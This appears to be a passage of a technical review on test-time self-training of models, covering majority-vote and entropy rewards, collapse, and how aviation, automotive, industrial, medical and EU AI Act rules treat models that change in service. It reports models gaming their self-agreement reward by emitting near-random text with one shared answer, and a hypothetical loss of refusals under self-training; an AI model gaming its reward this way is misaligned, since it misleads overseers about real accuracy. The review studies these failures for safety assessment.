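| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

A real update moves only part of this distance. But He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether it was right or wrong.

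### When the majority is wrong

Sampling more answers doesn't help if the model favours the wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a question with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ below one half, the probability that a vote among m samples picks the wrong answer is at least

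1 − e^(−2m(½ − ρ)²)

When ρ is 0.4, the vote is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 samples and more than 99.99% of the time with 501, so drawing more samples makes the wrong label more likely. In general, the model's answers alone can't show whether the vote is wrong, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one.

Errors that a model makes consistently limit any method that trusts only strong majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies strict criteria before it rewards an answer, which should remove labels that won by chance but not consistent errors. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these errors occur especially on complex reasoning tasks.

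Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong label often does little harm. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the vote was initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0.

Even when most rewards are correct, as with that 92%, training can still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose that 16 of 100 responses share one wrong answer, 4 are right, and 80 give assorted other wrong answers. Those 80 correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are correct, but all 16 positive rewards go to the shared wrong answer and the right answers get nothing.

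Training a language model on its own majority-vote answers can improve its performance on other questions even when those answers are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the vote was almost always wrong, and training on them still raised scores on two separate tests. Press et al. found that an image classifier also improved after adapting only on pictures it had misclassified.

### Large gains in a few steps

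*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to minimise the average entropy of its next-token distributions over its own responses, instead of using a vote. The training used a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, and took 10 updates.

The table compares this with TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems. Zuo and colleagues measure training in episodes, or passes through the questions, instead of updates.

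| Method | Model | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 80 episodes |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 10 episodes |
| TTRL | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 | 10 episodes |
| Entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 53.0 | 78.8 | 10 updates |

TTRL trained on each benchmark's questions before answering them for a score. A user who wants an answer now can't wait for 80 passes through a set of questions, and Zuo and colleagues leave live streams of questions to future work. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

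The entropy result has weaknesses too. Gao and colleagues chose their problem by looking for one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which requires labels. Average scores differed by up to a factor of two between runs in which only the random seed changed. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and it lowered the score from 44.1% to 39.1% for a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

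Some models may also have seen the benchmark problems in training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this with a model trained from scratch on data that excluded such problems, and still reports substantial gains.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used low entropy as the only reward. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did at least as well as versions trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples.

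Part of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for confidence and counted its answers on MATH-500:

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

After 20 updates, the model solved two fewer problems, but a program that grades only correctly formatted answers would record a gain of 28. The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, which is still a clear decline.

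### Longer training and the same answer for everyone

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own responses. Accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. These responses earned the maximum reward because they all agreed.

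Other studies found the same rise and fall:

| Study | Model | Training set | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 problems | Peak at 400–600 updates |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | About 17,000 problems | Collapse near 1,000 updates with the most stable settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three small Qwen models | 7,500 problems | Peak at about 20 updates |
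| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 problem | Peak at about 10 updates |

The one exception in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was a Qwen mathematics model that kept improving throughout its run. How a model fails also depends on the reward. In work by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself.

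The number of problems also mattered. In experiments by He and colleagues, which gave every run 600 updates, majority-vote training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the models consistently learned to agree on wrong answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that votes on a small set soon become unanimous. All responses then get the same reward, and the updates stop. Entropy minimisation continues to update the model while any token remains uncertain, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw a decline with only one problem.

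Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size with a model much like the earlier example of four inputs and a shared bias. Each question i has two possible answers and a logit

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ sets the strength of that shared effect. With three samples per question, the average push on the logit is

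F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the first answer. The push always favours the answer that is already more likely.

If half the questions lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. A small imbalance in v grows, however, as long as most questions are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79. Adding questions gives each one a smaller share of the training, so they settle more slowly and the imbalance has longer to grow. All the questions end up with the same answer once their number exceeds roughly

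N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F_max/F))

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F is the initial push, and F_max is 0.096. With illustrative values of 0.1 for λ and 0.01 for δ, the limit is about 660 questions if the model starts out 60% confident in its preferred answers, and about 3,400 if it starts out 70% confident.

Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely in a small language-model-style network, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than always predicting collapse would have been. Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch, similar to SHOT's diversity term. It stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but the network then failed in another collective way and still lost accuracy.

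A deployed assistant keeps receiving new questions, so stability on small, fixed sets of questions does not justify letting it learn continuously. It would be safer to adapt a copy to one small set, answer those questions and discard the copy.

### Outside checks and other remedies

Shafayat and colleagues found that a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to show when to stop training. Training was also much more stable, with comparable accuracy, when they took all the pseudo-labels from the original model. Fixed labels break the feedback loop but keep every mistake the original model made.

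Chen and colleagues also applied ZeroSiam, which penalises shortcuts that a small added layer can learn, to language-model reasoning. They report better stability than earlier methods with almost no extra overhead. However, their detailed measurements of how it resists collapse come from images. ZeroSiam also provides no way to check whether a confident answer is true.

Many language tasks have an advantage over image recognition because a program can check the answer. A compiler can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct the vote when a popular answer is wrong. A reliable check provides the error signal that adaptation normally lacks, which makes the method closer to supervised online learning.

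Asking the model to check its own answers is weaker. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow requests, improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. For an untuned version, the method worked with only one of the two checking prompts. A few lines of code can check a Countdown answer exactly, so an operator would do better to use those.

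### Text that keeps changing subject

Liu and colleagues designed CTTA-T for text that changes over time, not for repeated attempts at one problem. It was the only adaptation method that beat the frozen model in their long question-answering tests.

Like CoTTA, it uses a teacher and a student and restores some weights at random. If the teacher is uncertain about an input, the method runs the teacher several times on that input with random internal signals switched off. It gives more weight to answers that stay consistent across the runs, and skips the input if no answer does.

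The unusual part is how the teacher learns. The program measures the change d in the main directions along which the text features vary, and chooses the teacher's new weights to minimise

d(θ − θ_student)² + (1 − d)(θ − θ_teacher)²

The teacher's updated weights are θ = d·θ_student + (1 − d)·θ_teacher, where d is larger when the text changes more. Copying more from the student helps the teacher keep up with a new subject, but the student's pseudo-labels are also least reliable when the change is large. PeTTA instead pulls the model harder towards the source as it drifts.

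### Changing behaviour without changing weights

An assistant can remember a user's name without changing its weights, by storing a note and adding it to later prompts. Retrieval similarly finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues also have a version of entropy minimisation that adjusts the logits while the model writes, without changing the weights.

These methods can still cause lasting errors, for instance if a false note stays in memory. But an operator can read and delete a note, which is impossible with an error spread across billions of weights. Tests of the original weights also still apply to the model in use, although its behaviour with the added text needs testing too.

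In November 2026, Wang and colleagues described fixing a model's parameters before deployment as the conventional practice. Their description covers the field in general, so a particular product may differ. An assessor should ask the supplier whether using the product changes the model's weights directly, or whether the supplier does scheduled retraining, in which it collects conversations and trains a later version that it tests before release.

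### Open-ended answers and safety training

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two good letters of advice may have almost no sentences in common, so there is no obvious majority to reward. Entropy can be computed for any text, but it is a poor measure of good advice, and rewarding low entropy can favour repetitive text.

Instruction-tuned assistants may also have less to gain. Zhang and colleagues found little improvement when they rewarded such models for confidence, probably because the models already followed the required format. Zuo and colleagues got average gains of 8 to 11 points on two such models, but they used votes among the models' answers to the test questions themselves.

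Developers also train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and self-training changes the same weights. Neither a vote nor an entropy loss specifically protects refusals. If an operator sorted responses into "refuses" and "complies" and rewarded the majority, a model that refused a harmful request 40% of the time would learn to refuse it less. This risk is hypothetical, and mathematics scores can't show whether it occurs in practice. An operator who lets the weights change would have to repeat the safety tests on the updated model.

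## What safety standards and laws require of a model that changes in service

Most safety rules assume that a model stays the same after approval, but adaptation changes it in service. European aviation guidance covers only frozen models, while the US medical regulator and the EU's AI Act allow changes that the developer planned in advance.

To compare the rules, suppose an image classifier runs Tent and updates itself after every batch of 64 images. At ten images a second, it goes through 13,500 versions a day. It might be part of an aircraft, a car, a factory machine or a hospital scanner.

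### Aviation: approval of a frozen model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives early guidance to companies seeking approval, and it covers only models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval. It explicitly excludes online learning.

EASA also restricts how much can depend on a model. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) down to level D (minor) and E (none). EASA will initially accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It considers the methods for assuring unsupervised learning, including those for bounding a model's error on new data, less mature than those for supervised learning.

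This does not make Tent acceptable at level D, because the restriction applies only to models already within the paper's scope. The restriction could affect an engineer who adapts a model on the ground with unlabelled images, using a method such as SHOT, and then freezes it. EASA might treat the result as unsupervised learning and limit it to level D, even if the original model was trained on labelled data.

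Tent also conflicts with how EASA expects developers to work. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American policy by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA separates training from use and expects developers to be able to trace how they produced each version of a model. Tent trains the model while it is in use. A recorder could store every image so that engineers could reconstruct any of the day's 13,500 versions, but nobody would have tested those versions before the aircraft relied on them.

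A further conflict concerns the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a model must work. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by three Airbus engineers, gives the hypothetical example of an aerial refuelling detector that must work in four lighting conditions, each supplying a quarter of the images in the main datasets. Under this approach, fog is either a condition that developers have trained and tested for, or one in which nobody should rely on the detector. But models are usually adapted to handle conditions that their training did not cover.

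EASA's concept paper only left online learning out of its scope, but the agency's position has since become firmer. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with draft specifications for trustworthy AI. In *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's trade article about the proposal, EASA states that online learning during operation is "not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers must train offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

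The specifications are still a proposal. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. A status paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference lists the first notice among the agency's recent work, but not the second.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself allow a model to adapt in service, since developers can train a model that way before approval and then freeze it. EASA's announcement does not mention online learning.

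### The aviation industry's draft standard and the FAA

Manufacturers are writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to "non-adaptive" supervised learning at level C or below. The presentation lists the exclusion of online learning among the draft's safety measures. It also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Tent would change the software with each batch, and nobody would have determined which category the new version belonged to.

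The standard is late. The presentation gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group, still lists ED-324 on its web page as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A second issue will cover more techniques, and the group plans a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027. Neither plan includes a method for approving models that learn in service.

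The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats models that change in service as a separate problem to solve later. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and calls for a different assurance method for each. The FAA warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that reduce performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first approvals to go to models that stay fixed after deployment.

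The FAA can consider unusual designs by agreeing on a method of approval for a single project. The equipment maker Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is static, works at level D and only gives advice. A company that wanted to fly an adapting model could ask for a similar agreement, but it would have to propose the missing assurance method itself.

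### Cars: retrain, approve, then redeploy

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the main international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its clause on measures during operation covers monitoring vehicles in the field, retraining, re-approval and redeployment. A manufacturer that found that its classifier failed in fog could therefore collect images, train a new version, get it approved and send it to the cars.

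Tent puts each new version into use immediately, so any approval could only come afterwards. Applied literally to every update, the specification would require 13,500 approvals a day for each car. A manufacturer could instead seek approval for the update rule, with limits on what it may do. The manufacturer would then have to show that every model the rule could produce within those limits was safe, which is much harder than testing one model.

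ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 156 is binding in the EU and other places that apply it. It requires manufacturers to control software updates and to assess, before release, whether an update affects a system the authorities have approved. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. Tent changes parameters without a package, so the definition does not clearly cover it. This looks like a gap in the wording and should not count as permission, since the manufacturer would have to assess the same change if it sent it over the air.

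### Factory machines and other industrial systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry standards build on it. It defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. For a system in continuous use, level 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

At levels 2 to 4, the 2010 edition of its software part advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against dynamic reconfiguration. A developer who uses either technique at these levels has to justify it to the assessor. Neither entry clearly describes a neural network that updates itself, because the edition predates modern deep learning. The rules on modification are a more definite obstacle, because they require an authorised request, an analysis of the effects and renewed verification for each software change, and Tent provides none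 of these.

A frozen classifier is also hard to fit into IEC 61508. A classifier that is 99% accurate and processes ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour. Most of these may be harmless, but the developer has to show that other safeguards stop nearly all the rest from causing harm.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, tries to connect AI with this older framework. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

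- Class I: developers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A frozen image classifier with good test data might be in Class II. Tent probably belongs in Class III when people's safety depends on its answers, because no known method shows in advance how accurate Tent will remain on an arbitrary stream. The document is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. If a supplier cites TS 22440, the assessor should ask which draft or edition the supplier used and which clause covers a model that changes itself.

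### Medical devices: changes planned in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can get future changes to a medical device approved along with the device itself. It submits a predetermined change control plan, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, it can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress in their summary that the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as the plan sets out.

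A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

The guidance covers changes that software makes without human involvement as well as manual ones, and it allows devices to develop differently at different hospitals. A plan could therefore, in principle, include adaptation on the device, unlike in aviation.

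Plain Tent would still fail at the second part, the protocol, which has to specify how the manufacturer establishes the correct answers in its test data and what performance an update must reach before release. Tent has no correct answers to test against and releases every update. Falling entropy would be a poor acceptance test because a collapsed model would pass it.

A modified version could come closer. The device could adapt a copy of the model and test it on perhaps 1,000 labelled scans from the same hospital. The copy would replace the model in use only if it detected at least as many tumours without raising more false alarms. Even ten updates a day would require only 10,000 test predictions, so computation would not be the main difficulty. The hospital would have to keep the labelled scans representative, since accuracy on images from an old scanner is weak evidence of accuracy on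 images from a new one. It would also need fresh scans from time to time, because a bad update is more likely to pass by chance when many are tested on the same set.

### The EU AI Act

Of the laws discussed here, only the AI Act has provisions written specifically for AI systems that keep learning. Its definition of AI includes systems that may adapt after deployment, so a model does not fall outside the law by changing itself. Two of its provisions matter most for high-risk systems, which include many safety uses.

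Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This wording fits Tent, whose predictions directly shape its updates, less well than it fits a system whose decisions affect the data it later collects. But because the rule covers systems that continue to learn, a supplier would find it hard to argue that it does not apply to a model learning from its own errors.

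Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

A provider could easily document Tent's learning rate, the layers it changes and the interval between resets. Describing the resulting performance is much harder, because in the long tests the same method with the same settings did well in one run and failed in another. The provider would need to set a minimum accuracy that the system could enforce, for example by labelling a sample of inputs and stopping adaptation if accuracy on the sample fell below that minimum.

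Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, and its requirements take effect through each industry's own rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The exemption in Article 43 is in a different part, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot use it to avoid EASA's restrictions.

The Act's start dates have also been under revision. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A document published by the Council of the EU gives 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the original start dates for most high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The later date in each pair applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so those obligations had not begun by December 2026 on either timetable. The European Parliament adopted its position, *Simplification of the implementation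 of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 June 2026. The original dates stand unless an amending regulation has taken effect, so a supplier who relies on later ones should cite that regulation's publication in the EU's Official Journal.

### Excluded, or not yet reached

A regulator that has considered adaptation and ruled it out has usually identified a risk, and an applicant would need evidence about that risk to change the regulator's decision. If a rule does not cover adaptation, an applicant may be able to propose its own method. The table shows how each regime applies to the classifier running Tent.

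| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Result for Tent | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | No route to approval | Out of scope |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Not permitted in certified operation | Excluded for now |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Developers could not use the standard for it | Excluded to limit risk |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Not among the first approvals | Not yet reached; FAA wants a separate method |
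| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | Each update would need approval before use | Retraining allowed; no clear route for Tent |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Binding where adopted | Unclear, because there is no update package | Not clearly addressed |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Published | Fails the rules on modification | Not addressed by name, but blocked in practice |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, guidance only | Probably Class III | Neither allowed nor forbidden |
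| FDA change control plans | Final guidance | Fails without an acceptance test | Allowed within preset limits |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk rules phased in | Possible if the provider sets and meets performance limits | Allowed within preset limits |

EASA's Issue 02 says it does not cover advanced automation "yet", but it leaves out online learning without using that word. This is a small sign that EASA expected to fill the first gap, but not necessarily the second. The proposed Issue 03 then included advanced automation.

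Some forms of adaptation might avoid these restrictions. If a program starts from the source parameters for every input, adapts to that input alone and fixes its random choices, the whole procedure is a fixed function. The same image always gives the same answer, so developers can test the procedure as they would test a frozen model. This also holds for recomputed batch statistics if developers treat the whole batch as the input. An aviation authority might still object to a training step on board an aircraft.

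A more conventional option is to prepare several frozen versions of the model. Developers could adapt the scales and shifts separately for clear weather, fog and night, test each set on labelled data, and submit them all for approval. The car or aircraft would switch between them using a light sensor or visibility meter. This would not help in conditions the developers had not prepared for, but they would have tested every version in use, and the rules for frozen models could apply.

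## Arguing that adaptation without labels is safe enough

Where the rules allow adaptation, the supplier still has to show that it is safe, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tests can provide much of the evidence for a frozen model, but if the model adapts, the argument also has to cover versions that don't exist yet.

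### Four positions on freezing

Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars mostly begin with a frozen model. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) considered only models that finish learning before they enter service in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF. They call this restriction "reasonable and pragmatic", which is a weaker claim than saying online learning is unsafe. Jacklin (2008) argues more directly in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that good practice is to use a fixed design wherever it performs acceptably, because engineers have proven techniques for analysing fixed controllers but only immature ones for adaptive controllers.

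A fixed design can still have several settings. In gain scheduling, engineers prepare and test a set of controller settings for each combination of speed and altitude, and the flight computer selects among them. The previous section suggested an equivalent for images, in which a light sensor switches between frozen models. Jacklin points out that gain scheduling fails when designers can't list the conditions in advance, as with damage to a wing. The case for freezing is therefore strongest when designers can list them.

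A second group would allow adaptation within proven bounds. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region of acceptable parameters in advance and keep every update inside it. If the proof holds, nobody has to re-approve the model after each update.

Others would let an adapting model inform decisions but not make them. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA by NASA and the manufacturer Honeywell, reports that adaptive monitoring and planning tools typically run offline, where people can check the results before acting. This protects people only if someone does check. If a hospital model chooses which scans a radiologist sees, no radiologist checks its decisions about the others.

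The fourth position is that freezing a model is also hazardous. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call regular updates "a prerequisite to safe deployment", because inputs shift and people discover new vulnerabilities. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, cites an industry roadmap that makes adaptability a fundamental requirement of autonomous systems, but warns in the same slides that incorrect learning is worse than no learning.

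The fourth position is right that a frozen model can become dangerous, but scheduled retraining with labels also updates the model. To justify adaptation without labels, a supplier would have to show that the frozen model becomes dangerous faster than people can retrain it, and that adaptation reduces the danger.

### Why test results expire

Suppose a supplier claims that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5% when p is at the claimed limit:

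n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the plan allows one failure, the last figure rises to about 47,000. The formula assumes the system stays the same and the trials reflect the conditions of use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) expresses the second assumption by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation. The resulting error rate is equivalent to the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508.

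Freezing a model satisfies only the first assumption, so developers still need separate trials for conditions such as fog. Adaptation violates even that assumption. The Tent classifier in the previous section goes through 13,500 versions a day, and testing each one would take about 400 million labelled images a day, nearly 500 times as many as the camera records.

Most updates are tiny, and some evidence carries over from one version of the model to the next. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound as the cap on overrides described earlier: the new model's error rate exceeds the old one's by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. But using the bound requires knowing the frozen model's error rate in the new conditions, and under a limit as strict as 1 in 10,000, the two models could almost never disagree.

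A supplier could also count a whole run as one trial. If the model returns to its source parameters every night, a trial is one day, and a failure is any day on which accuracy falls below a set limit. Showing that fewer than 1 day in 10,000 fails would take one camera 82 years, or 1,000 cameras one month. But cameras in the same city share weather, so their days are not independent trials.

### What adaptive flight control had to show

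Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft. An adaptive controller has infinitely many possible parameter values, even within a limited range, so tests can't cover them all. Testers also can't easily determine the correct output, because it depends on what the controller has learned. The study therefore recommends starting with a safety case for the whole system, deriving requirements from it, and relying more on mathematical analysis than on tests. For an example flight controller, it sets five objectives:

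- prove that the learning is stable and converges;
- check this in flight, with limits on inputs and learned values;
- let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate;
- prevent dangerous jolts when it switches on or off;
- stop it from learning from noise or drifting away from a good solution.

The study did not provide a complete method. It found no known way to sort the learned values into a manageable number of equivalent groups, or to measure how much of their range the tests had covered. Two years later, Nguyen reported that nobody had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace.

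Limits on learned values and rules for switching would suit an adapting classifier as well. The first objective is where the analogy fails. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe the typical learning rule for a controller, which has the form

new parameters = old parameters + K · (measured state − predicted state)

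where K sets the speed of learning. If the controller predicts a roll rate of 5 degrees per second and the sensors measure 3, the prediction is off by 2, however confident the controller was. Engineers can then look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero only when the error is zero and that never increases as the controller learns. If they find one, they can prove that the error stays within limits.

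For a classifier, the measured state would be the true label, which is unavailable without labeled data. Tent uses entropy instead. A collapsed model also has low entropy, so proving that entropy settles would not show that the model is accurate.

Adaptation has problems even with a real error signal. Jacklin and colleagues explain that when a controller already performs well, most of the remaining variation is sensor noise, which the algorithm may learn from. Nguyen shows that a learned parameter can grow without limit while the disturbance stays bounded. Clamping the parameter to a known range prevents this but makes the aircraft follow commands less accurately. A classifier that adapts without labels has these problems and also lacks the error signal.

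### Certifying the update procedure

If nobody can test every version, a supplier might certify the procedure that produces them. Ariq and colleagues propose a test that accepts an update only if it provably improves on a fixed baseline, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Their basic bound is

change in error on new data ≤ change in error on source data + B·d + 2a + ν

Here d is the distance between the old and new input distributions, and B limits how much that distance can affect the comparison between the two models. The term a covers approximation error, and ν covers any change in the relation between inputs and labels. The operator can't bound ν using unlabelled inputs alone, so they have to assume a value for it or collect labels.

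The method works on small problems. In one example with two possible inputs, a version of the test that accounts for the direction of the shift accepted a helpful update in all 1,000 repetitions and never accepted a harmful one. But on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, it rejected every update. Adapting without the test would have raised the average error by up to 2.75 percentage points in the planned experiments, so rejecting the updates prevented harm. It also gave up some gains, each less than a percentage point, that an audit with 10,000 labels could identify.

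The bound was useless for Tent on corrupted images because one of its terms alone averaged 45.9 percentage points, which led the test to reject every run. The networks also did not meet the theorem's conditions. Ariq and colleagues conclude that useful certificates for unrestricted neural networks remain an open problem. Their guarantees also don't cover streams that keep changing.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes a range that contains every parameter value training could reach if an attacker manipulated a limited part of the data. In adaptation, the operator controls none of the data, so the limit has to come from the updates. Suppose a program caps each parameter's change at 0.0001 per update. After 1,000 updates, every parameter is within 0.1 of its source value, whatever the images showed. After a day of 13,500 updates, the limit is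 1.35, enough to reverse the sign of a scale that started at 1. Capping updates and resetting often puts a firm limit on how far the parameters can move, but someone still has to prove that every model within that limit is acceptable.

Procedures that include a human expert are easier to certify. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the robot's weights stay frozen, and an expert takes over when the robot's predicted uncertainty passes a threshold. The robot stores the expert's corrections in a memory and consults them later. This raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points, but the correct actions came from the expert.

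### Certifying an envelope of parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to prove that every model within a set range of parameters, here called the envelope, is acceptable. Suppose a model detects a pedestrian when y = γx + β is above zero, with source values of γ = 1 and β = 0. The envelope allows γ from 0.9 to 1.1 and β from −0.3 to 0.3. For an image with x = 2, y lies between 1.5 and 2.5, so every model in the envelope detects the pedestrian. For x = 0.2, y lies between −0.12 and 0.52, so some models may miss it. If an update proposes β = 0.37, the program clamps it to 0.3.

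An envelope could keep a test valid as the model adapts. An image would pass only if the bounds prove that every model in the envelope is right about it, so the result wouldn't depend on which version is running. If 29,956 independent images all passed, they would support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 for all versions at once. The developers must set the envelope before the test, and the images must come from the conditions in which the model will be used.

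Current methods are far from this. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The tests on handwritten digits used a small network with two convolutional layers. For the larger ResNet-18, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the final layer after the first task, whereas Tent changes layers throughout the network. Tent also recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch, and an envelope for the scales and shifts alone would not cover those statistics.

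The guarantee also doesn't cover performance on the new task, only on the old one. A car with such an envelope could be guaranteed to keep its clear-weather accuracy and still get worse in fog. Developers could compute the envelope on labelled images of fog, but they could then also train a model on those images and freeze it.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to programs that choose actions, for example to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Clamped updates preserved safety on the original task. A penalty based on Fisher information, similar to EATA's, did not, because a strong enough reward can override a penalty. The method needs a rule that identifies unsafe actions in each state, and for a pedestrian detector that rule would have to recognise pedestrians.

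### Certifying the surrounding system

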